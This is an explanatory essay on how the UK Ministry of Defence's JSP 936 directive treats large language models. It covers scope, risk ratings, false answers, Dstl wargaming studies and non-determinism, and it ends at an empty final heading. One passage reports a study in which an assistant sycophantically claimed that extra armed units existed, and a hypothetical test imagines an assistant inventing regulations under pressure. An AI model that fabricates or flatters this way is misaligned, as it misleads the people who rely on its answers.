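# How the UK Ministry of Defence's JSP 936 treats the behaviour of large language models

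## What JSP 936 is and which language models it covers

The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) governs how the ministry's staff develop, buy, test and use AI. A Joint Service Publication (JSP) is a policy document that applies across the armed forces and the ministry's civilian branches. Part 1 of JSP 936, the directive, contains the requirements, and Part 2 contains guidance on meeting them. The Cove, an Australian Army website, dates version 1.1 of the directive to 13 November 2024. In October 2025 the ministry described JSP 936 as its "principal policy framework" for safe and responsible AI.

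The directive deals with all kinds of AI, from software that recognises objects in surveillance images to systems that plan supply routes. These include large language models (LLMs), which learn to produce text from large quantities of existing text and are used in chatbots and writing assistants. LLMs bring particular problems: they can produce fluent but false statements, give different answers to the same question, and reproduce the prejudices of the text they learned from, and people may trust them more than they should. What the directive requires of people who use LLMs depends on how binding it is and whether it covers the model in question.

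### Who issued it and whom it binds

The ministry's Director General Delivery and Strategy owns the directive. Alison Stevenson held that post when she signed the foreword. The Defence AI and Autonomy Unit (DAU) and the Defence AI Centre (DAIC) manage the directive, with the DAU setting policy and the DAIC giving technical guidance. The foreword ends with a disclosure that an "AI/Human partnership" helped produce that page and the cover page, and that humans alone wrote the rest.

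Paragraph 15 requires all ministry staff to apply the directive at every stage of a system's life, from pre-concept to disposal. It specifically names researchers, the customers who set requirements, delivery teams, trials units, policy makers and end users, but not companies. A footnote extends "end users" to anyone who uses a capability, whatever their service or rank. The ministry hopes to meet the requirements with its suppliers as a "shared endeavour", but in practice suppliers take on the duties through the terms that ministry staff put in their contracts.

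In JSP 936, "must" marks a compulsory requirement, while "should" marks recommended good practice, which staff ought to consider and apply as far as they can in the context. For example, staff must label every AI-based digital system within scope, and must state in any document produced with AI's help that AI was used (paragraphs 39 and 40). When a system advises an operator, staff should identify other sources of the same information (paragraph 42).

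The cover note allows some leeway even on the compulsory part. It describes the directive as in many ways "the aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools and frameworks are still in development. Organisations that cannot yet meet a requirement should understand the risk and plan a route to compliance. The ministry wants them to learn by doing and does not want the rules to unintentionally hinder research. The Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024) show the same approach six months earlier. Officials told the panel's outside experts that they were "on a journey" with the policy, and had arranged for the Army and the Submarine Delivery Agency, two of the frontrunners, to describe how they were applying it.

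Progress since then has been partial. The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) described the work as still at a "formative stage". Some of the missing tools are now available. The law firm Burges Salmon reports that the DAIC published an AI Practitioner's Handbook in 2026 to support work under JSP 936. But in June 2026 Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow identified eight areas of practical difficulty in applying the directive, including the adequacy of evidence and argument. Their abstract appears in PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*.

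JSP 936 contains compulsory rules but describes an ideal. The most plausible reading is that missing a "must" does not by itself stop a project, but creates a gap that somebody has to treat as a risk and plan to close. Two rules look firmer. Under paragraph 91, staff must safely halt deployment or development where a system presents unacceptable ethical risks, for instance because severe harm is already happening. Under paragraph 206, they must not adopt AI where the available assurance (the evidence and argument that justify confidence in a system) is so weak that too much risk remains. The cover note does not single out either rule as an exception, so reading them as firmer is also an inference.

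The body of the directive makes the same concession in a more orderly form, which the ministry calls tailoring. Paragraph 17 states that some AI may be unable to comply with some requirements and calls for a "demonstrably responsible approach". Paragraph 18 requires staff who tailor to assess the risk of doing so and manage the additional risk. Old systems that cannot meet the requirements go through the same procedure. Neither paragraph lists requirements that cannot be tailored or specifies who approves tailoring, though the approver presumably depends on the project's risk rating.

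Tailoring is likely to matter more for language models than for most AI. For example, paragraph 161 requires staff to assure and record the provenance of data from its collection until the AI takes it in. A team that trains a small model on its own maintenance records can do that, but a team that buys a commercial language model trained on text from across the web almost certainly cannot, and would have to tailor the requirement.

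### The principles, the operating conditions and the risk ratings

The ministry uses "dependability" to mean how much a user can rely on the safe, secure and correct operation of a system in a given context. The directive contains no scale for it. Under the directive, the more people rely on a system, the more confidence they need in it, and the risk owner, who accepts and answers for the risk, judges whether the evidence is good enough. Paragraph 76 requires staff to set performance targets but lets them choose the values. Such discretion is common. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a review of 37 UK and EU documents on assurance for AI in public services, found that they call for testing and oversight but leave important choices about measures and thresholds to providers and public bodies.

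Five ethical principles stand behind the detailed requirements. The ministry copied them word for word from the policy statement that came out with its AI strategy, the Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022). In substance, paragraph 49 calls for:

- Human-centricity: an assessment of the system's effects on people, good and bad, over its whole life.
- Responsibility: clear human responsibility for the system and accountability for its outcomes, with defined means of human control.
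- Understanding: an appropriate understanding of the system and its outputs among the relevant people, with ways of gaining it as an explicit part of the design.
- Bias and harm mitigation: active work to reduce the risk of unexpected or unintended biases and harms, including after the system learns, changes or moves to a new use.
- Reliability: demonstrable reliability, robustness and security.

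All five principles use the word "must", but only the one on bias and harm says who has to act: those responsible for the system. The ministry adds that teams will almost always have to balance the principles against each other, and that what counts as good will differ from one use to the next. For the same reason, it declines in the cover note to list acceptable and unacceptable systems. Compliance depends on how a system does something, not on what it does, so the directive has no list of approved or banned language models.

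The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which an AI system is designed to work. Under paragraph 74, nobody should expect AI to be reliable outside its ODD or free of error inside it. Staff must therefore limit the system's behaviour, for example by place, time or function, so that they can quantify the risk better. Paragraph 177 adds the stricter idea of an approved ODD, which is the environment in which the AI has actually shown acceptable performance. It is not entirely clear how firmly these rules bind a language model. For digital systems, which take in data and put out information, paragraph 38 says only that staff should identify the ODD. But paragraph 75 says that they must define the operating context of any AI component, and paragraph 74 treats operating context and ODD as the same thing.

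For a camera on a drone, the ODD might be a range of heights, weather and light. An ODD is harder to define for a language model, because users can type anything. A team could try to define it by function and source, such as questions in English about leave and pay, which the model answers from the current personnel rules. But users could just as easily ask about a grievance or a divorce. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) lists several assumptions of ordinary testing that are harder to rely on with agentic AI, which takes actions as well as giving answers. These include the assumptions that inputs can be specified and that behaviour is bounded. The assumption about inputs is already hard to rely on with a chatbot that only answers questions. The directive contains no worked example of an ODD for a language model.

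Who approves an AI project depends on its ethical risk rating. Paragraph 88 requires every use of AI to have an overall rating, which combines the impact of a harm with its likelihood. Minor and moderate risks stay with the Top Level Budget (TLB) organisation running the project, which is a part of the ministry such as the Army. Major risks go to defence-wide oversight, for example the committees that scrutinise military requirements and investments. Severe and critical risks go to the Second Permanent Under Secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or exceptionally to ministers. Weapons effects and "novel and contentious" applications merit special attention and are referred to the DAU if the ethical risk is high enough.

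The rating measures residual risk, which is the risk that remains if the controls are in place and working as intended. For a language model, the usual control is a person who reads the answer before acting on it. A team that counts on this reader will reach a lower rating, and so need only a more junior approver, whether or not the reader catches the errors. Outsiders also cannot easily see how teams reach a rating, because the criteria are in the Part 2 toolkit. *Supporting Resources*, a page that accompanies a set of discussion cards on AI ethics, describes that toolkit as not currently open to the general public. Paragraph 104 requires senior owners of "medium or high risk" projects to inform their Responsible AI Senior Officer (RAISO), the official who oversees AI in each TLB, but neither "medium" nor "high" is one of the five ratings.

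Staff must make the ethical risk assessment at the start of a project or programme, and again whenever a material change to its scope or outputs suggests that the risk has changed. The requirement to reassess is important for general-purpose models.

### Where the directive mentions language models

The term "large language model", or its abbreviation, occurs in six places.

| Place | Content | Force |
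|---|---|---|
| Figure 1 | Language models among the techniques in a diagram of AI | Illustration only |
| Paragraph 11 | Language models in human-resources applications, as an example of AI within scope | Scope |
| Paragraph 37 | A warning that believable but incorrect output may mislead operators into poor decisions | Warning, no instruction |
| Paragraph 53(g) | High energy use, as an example of environmental impact | Should consider |
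| Paragraph 84 | Use of language models for analysis in ministry-funded research | Should disclose, with the risk to scientific rigour |
| Glossary | Expansion of "LLM" | None |

None of these entries contains a "must". Every compulsory requirement that applies to a language model does so because the model is AI, and may have been written with a very different machine in mind. Only paragraph 37 concerns how a model's answers can affect the reader.

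JSP 936 also does not use the terms "hallucination", "foundation model" or "propensity" (what a model tends to do). The absence of "hallucination", the common name for a false statement that a language model presents as fact, matters little because paragraph 37 describes the problem in other words. The absence of "foundation model", which means a general-purpose model that its maker trains once on broad data for others to adapt to many uses, matters more because much of the directive's material on the AI lifecycle assumes a team that starts with a requirement, collects data for it and trains a model to meet it. Paragraph 166, on the re-use of existing models, comes closest to covering a team that buys a ready-made one.

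JSP 936 covers language models only briefly, although the Ministry of Defence was already familiar with them. *The Defence AI Playbook* (2024), which the ministry published ten months before version 1.1, described a pilot that gave users across Defence an interface to cloud-hosted language models. The playbook described the risks as "not well understood" and gave information security, intellectual property, and ethics and reputation as examples, but not false answers.

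The ministry has a reasonable case for saying little about particular techniques. It explains that Figure 1 is "deliberately vague and incomplete" because the field moves fast and a fuller list might exclude future techniques. General rules do stay useful for longer, but they leave a team working with a language model to decide what "correct operation" means for a system that writes prose.

### The scope rule, and one assistant in two uses

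Paragraph 11 of JSP 936 sets out its scope, which the ministry admits it cannot define precisely. Staff should take a pragmatic view, link the question to existing risk management, and pay particular attention to items that the ministry develops or buys "to meet a specific Defence need". The ministry's examples, which it calls non-definitive, place object recognition for surveillance, learning algorithms in command and control, language models in human-resources applications, and AI in decision-support tools, including tools that develop courses of action, within scope. Openly available search engines, predictive text on commercial phone messaging services, and common office productivity tools such as Microsoft's Copilot are out of scope, "where the risk associated with the resulting material is low". Footnote 2 makes users responsible for using these excluded tools properly, including keeping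 them secure and checking their output.

JSP 936 covers all human-resources applications, whatever their risk, apparently because the ministry counts them among the systems with direct implications for people (paragraph 96). It excludes all search engines, which was a safer choice when they returned lists of links than it is now that many return generated text. Whether it covers an office tool depends on the material the tool produces, so the same licence can be in scope for one use and out of scope for another.

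Suppose that an Army headquarters has a general writing assistant on its office computers. On Monday a captain uses it to turn her notes of a meeting about car parking into minutes. This is an office productivity tool, and the worst likely result is a wrong date or a misattributed complaint. The assistant is out of scope, and under footnote 2 the captain checks the minutes herself. (Minutes of a disciplinary hearing would be another matter.)

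On Thursday she pastes a dozen reports about a river crossing into the same assistant and asks for a planning brief with three courses of action for her commander. The exclusion no longer applies because the material is not low risk. If the assistant gets a bridge's load limit wrong, somebody may drive a vehicle that is too heavy onto it. Course-of-action development is also a listed example of a use within scope. The assistant is therefore covered, and many duties follow. The brief must state that AI helped to produce it. The use needs an ethical risk rating and an approver. Somebody must define the operating context, set performance targets and demonstrate that the assistant meets them.

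It is unclear who that somebody is, because the software has not changed, nobody has bought anything, and no project has begun. Paragraph 13 applies the requirements from the outset of capability development, and paragraph 86 ties the risk assessment to a project or programme. The captain has neither. Paragraph 15 does bind her as an end user, but she cannot run a test campaign in an afternoon. She also has no earlier assessment to rely on, because the assistant was out of scope when the headquarters installed it. If a team had built a dedicated planning tool, of the sort the ministry's playbook also describes, the directive would have applied from the first day. The general tool ends up doing the same job without going through any of the directive's checks.

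The rule makes sense because risk depends on use, a directive covering every spelling aid would create too much paperwork for the ministry, and the ordinary rules on security and risk management still apply to the captain. But it works only if someone decides beforehand what the assistant may do. A headquarters could treat planning as a foreseeable use and assess it when installing the tool, but paragraph 11 does not require this. It also does not specify who judges whether material is low risk.

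There is little evidence of what happens in practice. Thomas (2026), in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*, reported that, according to a Freedom of Information response, the ministry keeps no central record of this use and leaves individual staff to verify what AI generates. This is the arrangement in footnote 2, applied to documents that are not obviously low risk. Staff may still label the documents, as paragraph 40 requires, but the response suggests that the ministry would have trouble counting how many staff use AI this way.

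Pressure to use AI in planning is also growing. In June 2026 the UK government's *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline* announced the Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce, which is to bring AI into military planning and has exemptions from standard financial and procedural controls. Somebody ought to settle early whether a team under such an exemption would regard an ethical risk assessment as one of those procedural controls.

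### Performance tests and propensity tests

Once a language model is in scope, its risk owner needs evidence about it, which can come from two kinds of test. Performance tests measure how well a system does its task, while propensity tests measure what a model tends to do, and how often, when it could act otherwise.

Suppose an assistant answers questions about military regulations and cites the regulation it relies on. A performance test could ask it 200 questions, each answered by a regulation, and check its citations. If 196 are correct, it scores 98 per cent.

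The testers then write 200 questions that no regulation answers. When they ask these neutrally, the assistant nearly always replies that it can find no source. They then ask again, adding that the colonel needs a reference in ten minutes and will not accept a brief without one. Suppose that this time, in 60 of the 200 cases, the assistant cites a regulation that does not exist. This is a propensity test, and it needs the neutral round to show that the assistant was able to say it had no source. If the assistant had also made up regulations in the neutral round, the testers could not have told whether it tends to invent them under pressure or simply cannot recognise that a source is missing.

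Both results describe the same assistant, and a risk owner who saw only the 98 per cent would have a poor idea of what happens in a busy headquarters. Testers can unintentionally hide the problem through their choice of questions. *Beyond accuracy* found that leaving out disputed questions raised the accuracy that testers reported. Questions with no answer are at least as easy to leave out, because testers have no correct citation to mark the responses against.

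The directive frames its testing requirements throughout in terms of performance, including targets, requirements and monitoring in use. Paragraph 78 comes closest to requiring a propensity test. It says staff must define and demonstrate an appropriate response to inputs that they can reasonably expect but that lie outside the intended design. An unanswerable question from an impatient officer could well be such an input, with "no source found" as the appropriate response. Or a team might place the question inside the ODD, as one of the realistic edge cases that paragraph 170 requires it to cover. Either way, the team could run the second experiment without calling it a propensity test. But a team that drew its ODD around answerable questions and did not think to expect others could stop at the first experiment and report that it had met its target, unless the principle that people must appropriately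 understand a system requires more.

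## False but believable answers, and Dstl's wargaming study

In paragraph 37 of the directive, the Ministry of Defence (MOD) warns that "credibly incorrect outputs" from generative AI may mislead operators into poor decisions. The passage contrasts digital systems with robots. A robot that goes wrong usually does something visible, such as driving into a ditch. A digital system gives information to a person, so its faults may show up only in that person's later decisions.

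The word "credibly" is important because a garbled answer does little harm if the reader discards it, but a reader may accept a false answer that has the grammar, tone and detail of a correct one. For a false answer to do damage, the model has to produce it and somebody has to accept it. Paragraph 37 contains no instruction about either step, so a team has to look for its duties elsewhere in the directive.

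### Why language models make fluent errors

A language model writes by repeatedly calculating how likely each possible next piece of text is, given everything before it, and adding one of the likely pieces. Its developers train it to do this on a vast quantity of text. Every sentence in that text is an example of grammar and style, so the model learns those thoroughly, but it learns particular facts less reliably, especially those the text seldom mentions. It can therefore write as smoothly about an obscure river bridge as about Tower Bridge, and no step in the process checks whether the sentence is true. If many similar bridges can carry 60 tonnes, "60 tonnes" is a likely continuation whether or not it is true of the obscure one.

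Developers then train the model further by scoring its answers. This can teach it to say that it does not know, but it can also teach it to guess if the scorers prefer a complete answer to an admission of ignorance. *Simulation Agent* (2025), a proposal for connecting language models to simulations, attributes the errors to a more basic cause, the models' lack of a fundamental understanding of how the real world works. Researchers disagree about whether models lack this understanding, but the proposal's advice to take facts from somewhere other than the model holds either way.

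The usual way to do so is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A search program finds passages in a chosen set of documents that resemble the user's question and adds them to the model's input. RAG helps when the documents contain the answer and the search finds it, but the model can still misreport a passage or invent something to fill a gap between two passages. Air University's *Trustworthy Integration of Large Language Models*, a US Air Force research question about using RAG on the service's own data, lists "fabricating sources" among the known faults of language models, so a source cited in an answer may not exist.

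Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports that the second International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026, found that models' factual recall had improved over the previous year. The article also describes an Open Data Institute test in which chatbots still gave wrong answers about British public services. One answer wrongly stated that an applicant was ineligible if they received other benefits for the child. The institute describes the effects of such misinformation on the person asking as "likely invisible", since somebody who wrongly believes that they do not qualify may never apply. Greater accuracy does not entirely remove this danger and may make the remaining errors harder to notice, because a reader who has had fifty good answers has little reason to check the next.

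### What the directive requires about false answers

Suppose the captain's planning brief on the river crossing, described earlier, gives a bridge's load limit as 60 tonnes when the true figure is 40. Four paragraphs of the directive are most relevant to this kind of error, and only one of them contains a "must".

Paragraph 40 is the compulsory one. It requires the brief to state clearly that AI helped to produce it. The label does not show which sentences came from the assistant or whether anyone checked them, and it would look the same on a brief with the right figure. At best it prompts the commander to ask where the 60 tonnes came from. That prompt will probably weaken as more documents carry the label, and it disappears if somebody copies the figure into an unlabelled message. For high-risk products, paragraph 40 adds that information on how staff developed, used and assured the AI should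 be available to the person who owns the risk of the decision, though this part is not compulsory. A commander who learned that nobody had tested the assistant on engineering data would have a much better reason to doubt the figure.

Under paragraph 42, staff should identify alternative sources of the information that an AI gives as advice, and the provenance of those sources. Provenance matters because two briefs that agree may both have come from the same assistant. If the engineers have surveyed the bridge, their report exposes the mistake at once. But the ministry's stated purpose is to understand how much the AI influences the operator's decision, and the paragraph contains no instruction to consult the other sources each time. Some errors have no alternative source. The captain cannot look up what the enemy will do next, and if the assistant leaves a second bridge out of the brief,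 the captain has no statement to check.

Under paragraph 43, which covers kinds of error, staff should identify the influence and consequences of the AI's output and include them in the risk analysis of the whole system. A team that asked what would happen if the assistant overstated a load limit might well decide that load limits should always come from the engineers' records. This is probably the best protection in the four paragraphs, because it works even when the captain is tired. It fails for any kind of error the team did not think of. It also needs a realistic error rate, and a rate that sounds low for a single answer may be high for a document. If 2 per cent of an assistant's statements are wrong and a brief contains 50 statements, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent, assuming the errors are independent.

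Paragraph 207 allows some systems to produce a level of incorrect outputs if the overall outcome is acceptable, because the ministry believes that refusing to allow for this could lose the benefits of AI unnecessarily. This is sensible for a camera that misses a vehicle in one frame and finds it in the next. Errors in text do not cancel out in the same way, because 49 correct statements do not fix a wrong load limit. Whether a team can rely on paragraph 207 therefore depends on what people use the text for.

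The best case for relying on it comes from work for the ministry's own Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl). In *A challenging case for Artificial Intelligence*, Turner, Leggatt and colleagues argue that planners of major operations should want useful ideas from AI more than accurate ones, because a complex operation has no single correct plan. In early 2024 they had two former military planners work through the 1943 Allied invasion of Sicily using language models and retrieval. One tool identified parties with an interest in a given issue, including some the planners had not considered, and showed the passages each entry was based on. Another proposed conditions the operation should bring about. The planners questioned the quality of some of these proposals and had to spend extra time tracing their origins, but they found the new ideas useful and did not reject the output for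 inaccuracy.

This is reasonable evidence that language models can help people think. It is weaker evidence that errors do not matter, because the two planners belonged to the research team, had already planned this operation and had produced some of the data that the tools used. They were therefore unusually well placed to recognise a bad suggestion, which Turner and colleagues acknowledge as both a strength and a weakness of the evaluation. Somebody new to the scenario would find it harder to tell a party they had overlooked from one with no real interest in the matter. The displayed passages would help, though they show only whether the tool reported its documents faithfully, not whether the documents were right. The paper warns planners not to assume accuracy and to challenge what the AI produces, but paragraph 207 does not mention a reader who does this.

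Some of the directive's general rules are firmer. Under paragraph 82, staff must analyse the effects of reasonable failure modes and either reduce them through the design or tell the risk owner about what remains. Inventing facts is the best-known failure of language models, so a team could hardly leave it out of this analysis. Under paragraph 165, a model for real use must come with the information needed to judge the risk of using it, which should include its known errors and weaknesses. Paragraph 167 adds that models should provide measures of uncertainty that users can understand. These would help with answers that the model marks as doubtful, but not with confident mistakes.

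The compulsory rules here make people aware that a language model can be wrong. The measures that might expose a particular wrong answer, such as checking another source or, for important decisions, having an expert check it, are only recommended. A team could meet every "must" and still fail to catch the wrong figure of 60 tonnes, if its risk owner had accepted the remaining risk.

### Dstl's wargaming study

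Dstl has looked at this problem directly in wargaming, where it is easier than usual to check whether a language model is right. Dstl's *Large language models (LLMs) solve wargaming challenge* (July 2025) describes a six-month study that the laboratory funded at the engineering consultancy Frazer-Nash. The consultancy had published its own account, *How large language models could change the game in battlefield simulation*, three months earlier.

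The study concerned Command: Modern Operations, a program that simulates battles between sea, air and land units. Each scenario produces a very large amount of data, which an analyst has to use to work out what happened and why. The researchers asked whether a language model could answer the analyst's questions reliably and securely. They considered several technologies, including a model that ran on the user's own computers with RAG. A local model gives users more privacy and control over their data than an online service such as ChatGPT, although Frazer-Nash concedes that local models are less powerful. The researchers tested a set of possible uses in two phases and built a tool to measure the answers' accuracy and reliability.

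A simulation suits this purpose because it records what happened. If an analyst asks when a frigate sank, a tester can look up the true answer, which is often impossible after a real battle. Explanations are harder to check. Dstl reports that the research helped the analyst to understand the key factors behind a result, but a log of events doesn't state why one side lost. Somebody has to judge whether the explanation is correct, and a fluent but false one may persuade that person as well as the analyst.

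Even simple totals are difficult for RAG. Suppose the analyst asks how many missiles one side fired, and the log contains 30 launches. If the search program retrieves only 12 of them, the model may well report 12, in a clear sentence with references to genuine entries. Zhang and Li (2025), in *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs*, worked on a similar task at a Chinese state electronics group and concluded that a single instruction to a language model could not produce a high-quality report. They split the work into smaller tasks and had separate software tools compute the figures. *Simulation Agent* recommends a similar division, in which the simulation supplies the facts and the model only interprets them for the user. The NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *From Strategy to Code* reports that AI followed the rules of a wargame significantly better when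 testers provided them in a structured format. This work suggests that errors are less likely when the model has less to work out for itself. The British researchers may have done something similar, but neither published account describes how they handled totals.

Dstl concludes that language models can usefully query and pass on the results of complex wargames "if used in the right way". Frazer-Nash calls the answer "a resounding yes". Neither explains what the right way is, or publishes an error rate, the number of questions, the model's name, a definition of an accurate answer or a comparison with an analyst working unaided. A full report with the scores does not appear to be public.

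An outsider therefore cannot tell whether the system was wrong once in ten answers or once in a thousand, or whether it improved between the two phases. The study shows that Dstl thought accuracy worth measuring and was satisfied enough to publicise the work. The contractor's assessment of its own project adds little. The unpublished scores were not necessarily bad, since Dstl presumably has them and may have practical or security reasons for withholding them. But an error rate on a simulated battle seems fairly harmless to release.

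The missing figures matter under the directive. Paragraph 166 requires the risk owner to have enough information to understand the risk before anyone re-uses an existing model, and recommends that this include the model's known errors. A ministry team that wanted to adopt the wargaming system would struggle to understand that risk without seeing the unpublished results or repeating the tests. Under paragraph 84, an analyst who used the system in ministry-funded research should disclose this and analyse the risk to scientific rigour, which is difficult without an error rate. Paragraph 95 requires evidence that supports the ethical development and use of AI to be communicated as transparently as security allows, though it is unclear whether this covers an early research project. The scores would by now describe an old system, but the scoring tool could be useful for much longer because other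 teams could run it on newer models.

### Whether anyone is misled

The scoring tool measured the answers, but paragraph 37 is about people who act on them, so it also matters how often users accept false answers. If a model gives a false answer with probability *e*, and the user accepts a false answer with probability *a*, the user is misled with probability *e* × *a*. As an invented example, suppose one system is wrong 2 per cent of the time and its users, who have come to trust it, accept 90 per cent of its errors. They are misled in 1.8 per cent of cases. If another system is wrong 10 per cent of the time but its wary users accept only 10 per cent of its errors, they are misled in 1 per cent of cases. An accuracy score alone therefore cannot show which system misleads its users less often.

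*Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (2026) draws a similar distinction between verifying an AI's output and studying the user's experience. It cites evidence from aerial monitoring that accuracy alone is not enough to assess these systems, partly because models make overconfident errors.

*Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making* (Price, Coutino and colleagues, 2025) is the nearest British evidence on how people use these models. One of its five authors works at Dstl and the other four at CAE, a simulation company. Ten CAE employees, none with military experience, directed a drone, a patrol boat, a guard and other units to protect a simulated secure site from intruders and other threats. Each person did this four times, once for each combination of few or many threats, with or without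 an assistant built on language models that suggested the next step and answered questions.

Most of its suggestions seemed credible to the researchers, but it also invented things. It placed the main entrance on the north side of the site, beside an access road, where the map showed water. When asked whether more armed units could respond to a threat, it replied that more were available, although its instructions listed only one. The researchers saw this as an example of language models' tendency to agree with the person asking.

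Participants could easily have disproved both errors from the information on their screens, which is the sort of alternative source that paragraph 42 recommends. But reading the assistant's text took attention away from such checks. Participants spent about 20 per cent of their time looking at it, and about 25 per cent less time watching the simulation than they did without it. When there were many threats, they investigated 67 per cent of them with the assistant and 84 per cent without it, though the share they resolved hardly differed. The participants were few, all beginners, and used an unpolished interface, so these results are weak evidence about trained staff. They do suggest that people can have another source available and still lack the time to look at it.

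Participants also reported less trust in the assistant when they were busy, with an average score of 52.5 compared with 70 when there were few threats. This is mildly reassuring, since one might expect people under pressure to rely on it more. But lower reported trust does not show that participants checked the assistant's answers, and Price and colleagues did not report how often participants acted on false ones.

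Price and colleagues also did not objectively assess the assistant's accuracy. They read the logs and judged whether its suggestions were credible, but the errors in paragraph 37 are dangerous because they are credible. Their study gives detailed results about users. Frazer-Nash scored the accuracy of answers but did not publish the scores. Neither study reports the acceptance rate, *a*. A team could measure it by giving analysts a wargame log and a set of the model's answers, some of them known to be false, and counting how many of the false ones reached the analysts' reports.

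## Unpredictable answers, and Dstl's guide to assurance

An error rate describes many answers together, but a user normally asks a question once and acts on the reply. A language model can answer the same question correctly one time and wrongly another. Engineers call such a system non-deterministic. According to *Non-Deterministic Behaviour*, an entry in the AI risk framework of the finance-industry software foundation FINOS, this complicates testing and debugging. A fault that appears in one run may not appear in the next.

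### Why the same question gets different answers

The program running a language model normally picks at random among the likely next pieces of text. A setting called temperature controls how often the program picks a less likely piece. At a temperature of zero, it should always pick the most likely one, so the same prompt should always produce the same answer.

In practice, answers at temperature zero still vary slightly. In the experiment behind *Beyond accuracy*, GPT-4o sorted 1,200 questions to the British Prime Minister into 21 policy topics five times at temperature zero, with nothing changed between runs. On average, two runs gave different topics for 2.78 per cent of the questions, and 65 questions changed topic at least once. Small rounding differences in the supplier's computers are a likely cause.

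How a team sets up the model can matter more. The experiment also compared eight reasonable versions of the instructions, for example with and without worked examples. The versions had almost the same accuracy against human coders, from 68.2 to 70.3 per cent, but their answers differed from one another on 24.3 per cent of the questions. Two headquarters that set up the same model differently could therefore report similar accuracy while giving their staff different answers.

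Suppliers also replace the model behind a product. The experiment accessed GPT-4o through a general name, which a supplier can redirect to a newer version. The five identical runs took place about five months after the comparison of instructions, so the results do not show how much of the extra disagreement came from the instructions and how much from the gap in time. A headquarters that uses a commercial assistant will have the same difficulty unless its contract fixes the model version.

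### How the directive treats unpredictability

In paragraph 28, the MOD cites AI's "potential for unpredictable and opaque behaviour" as a reason to weigh the risks of adopting it against those of existing technology. For components with a major or higher risk, staff should record the reasons for their choice and get them agreed at the right level of the governance chain. In the river-crossing example, the existing technology includes the engineers' table of load limits. A language model has an obvious advantage in summarising a dozen reports, but it is hard to see what it adds to a table. A team that compares only whole systems could miss that AI may be the better choice for one part of a brief and not for another.

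Under paragraph 73, reliable AI need not be entirely predictable, provided that its behaviour meets the intended outcomes "within acceptable performance criteria". A model that words the same correct answer in five ways easily meets this standard, and one that suggests two different plans might too, if both would work.

The criteria need care, however, because assistants with the same average accuracy can behave very differently. Suppose that two assistants are each 95 per cent accurate. The variable one has a 5 per cent chance of error on every question, while the consistent one is always wrong on the same 5 per cent of questions. Testers can find the consistent assistant's weak subjects and keep users away from them, but asking it again will never expose a mistake. The variable assistant can be wrong on any subject, though a user who asks twice will usually see a wrong answer contradicted.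 A team that sets only an accuracy target, which is all that paragraph 76 seems to require, would treat the two as equal.

The limits on a system's behaviour that paragraph 75 requires can also reduce the risk from unpredictable answers and make it easier to measure. A unit can confine a drone to one valley or to daylight, but the useful limits on a language model mostly concern its function. A headquarters could make the assistant choose only among three crossings that engineers have surveyed. The model might still choose differently on different days, but staff could count how often it chose each one.

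Measurement matters more for a language model because testers cannot inspect it as they would an ordinary program. Engineers of ordinary software break each requirement into smaller ones until each corresponds to a piece of the program. "Recommend a safe crossing" becomes "reject any bridge that cannot carry the heaviest vehicle", which becomes an instruction to compare two numbers. A tester can trace the requirement to the instruction and back. Paragraph 139 states that this link is often lost at the most detailed level in AI, and in machine learning in particular. A language model has no line of code that compares the two numbers. Its behaviour depends on billions of numerical settings produced by training, so testers must rely mainly on its outputs. The ministry concludes that lost traceability and unpredictable outputs together increase risk, which strengthens the case for recording why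 a team chose AI.

Where a system learns a behaviour that engineers cannot break down in this way, paragraph 144 also requires staff to demonstrate that the training algorithm and the data requirements together meet the intent. A team that buys a commercial model has usually seen neither the algorithm nor the data requirements. It could tailor the requirement, or use an ordinary program for the load-limit check, which would keep at least that part traceable.

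Under paragraph 206, AI cannot be used if the evidence remains too weak. The ministry calls the risk in the assurance process itself "assurance risk". In practice, this means that a team may finish its checks with more confidence in the system than is justified. The ministry lists typical sources of this risk, including imprecise requirements, reduced traceability, excessive complexity and unpredictable specific behaviour. All four apply to a commercial language model, so the list cannot be used to tell an acceptable model from an unacceptable one, and the paragraph contains no threshold. The decision has to depend on the use. The same assistant might be acceptable for a first draft of a supply plan but too risky for choosing targets.

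### Where "no worse than before" breaks down

Where existing performance targets are acceptable, paragraph 77 of the directive suggests that AI may need only to be "Globally At Least Equivalent" (GALE), or no worse overall than what came before. Paragraph 208 applies this standard to risk. If people used to plan routes, for example, the risk of failure should be no greater when AI plans them.

This is a good reply to anyone who objects to unpredictability as such. Two staff officers who read the same reports will write different plans, and the Army still relies on staff officers. Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a short introductory guide, describes autonomous systems as tending to be "much more predictable than humans". But the remark is about systems, such as vehicles, that react to one another in a shared environment, so it is weak evidence about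 chatbots.

The argument works best for a system that does one job and replaces something with a known record. A general-purpose model may draft minutes, summarise intelligence and propose plans, so it replaces something different in each use. In some uses, such as producing three courses of action in an afternoon, it does something nobody did before. Even where people did the same work, a headquarters is unlikely to have recorded how often they made mistakes.

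A fair comparison must also account for how much people use the system. If officers write 10 plans a week and get 3 per cent wrong, a faulty plan appears about every three weeks. If an assistant gets only 2 per cent wrong but staff use it for 100 plans a week, two faulty plans appear every week. Dstl uses the term "exposure" for this amount of use, which grows with how widely and how long people use a system. Paragraph 208 compares the risk of the AI with the risk of what it replaces, but a team could easily compare the risk per plan and overlook the number of plans.

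A single model can also cause the same error in many places. Suppose 20 headquarters face the same question, and both human planners and a model have a 5 per cent chance of getting it wrong. If the planners work independently, one headquarters goes wrong on average, and the chance that all 20 do is practically nil. If all 20 rely on a model that always gives the same answer, the average is still one, but there is a 5 per cent chance that every headquarters makes the same mistake. Real models fall somewhere between these cases. The two arrangements would count as equal in a GALE argument based on average error rates. Making the model more consistent would increase the danger of a shared mistake.

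### The minister's "valid and repeatable" outcomes

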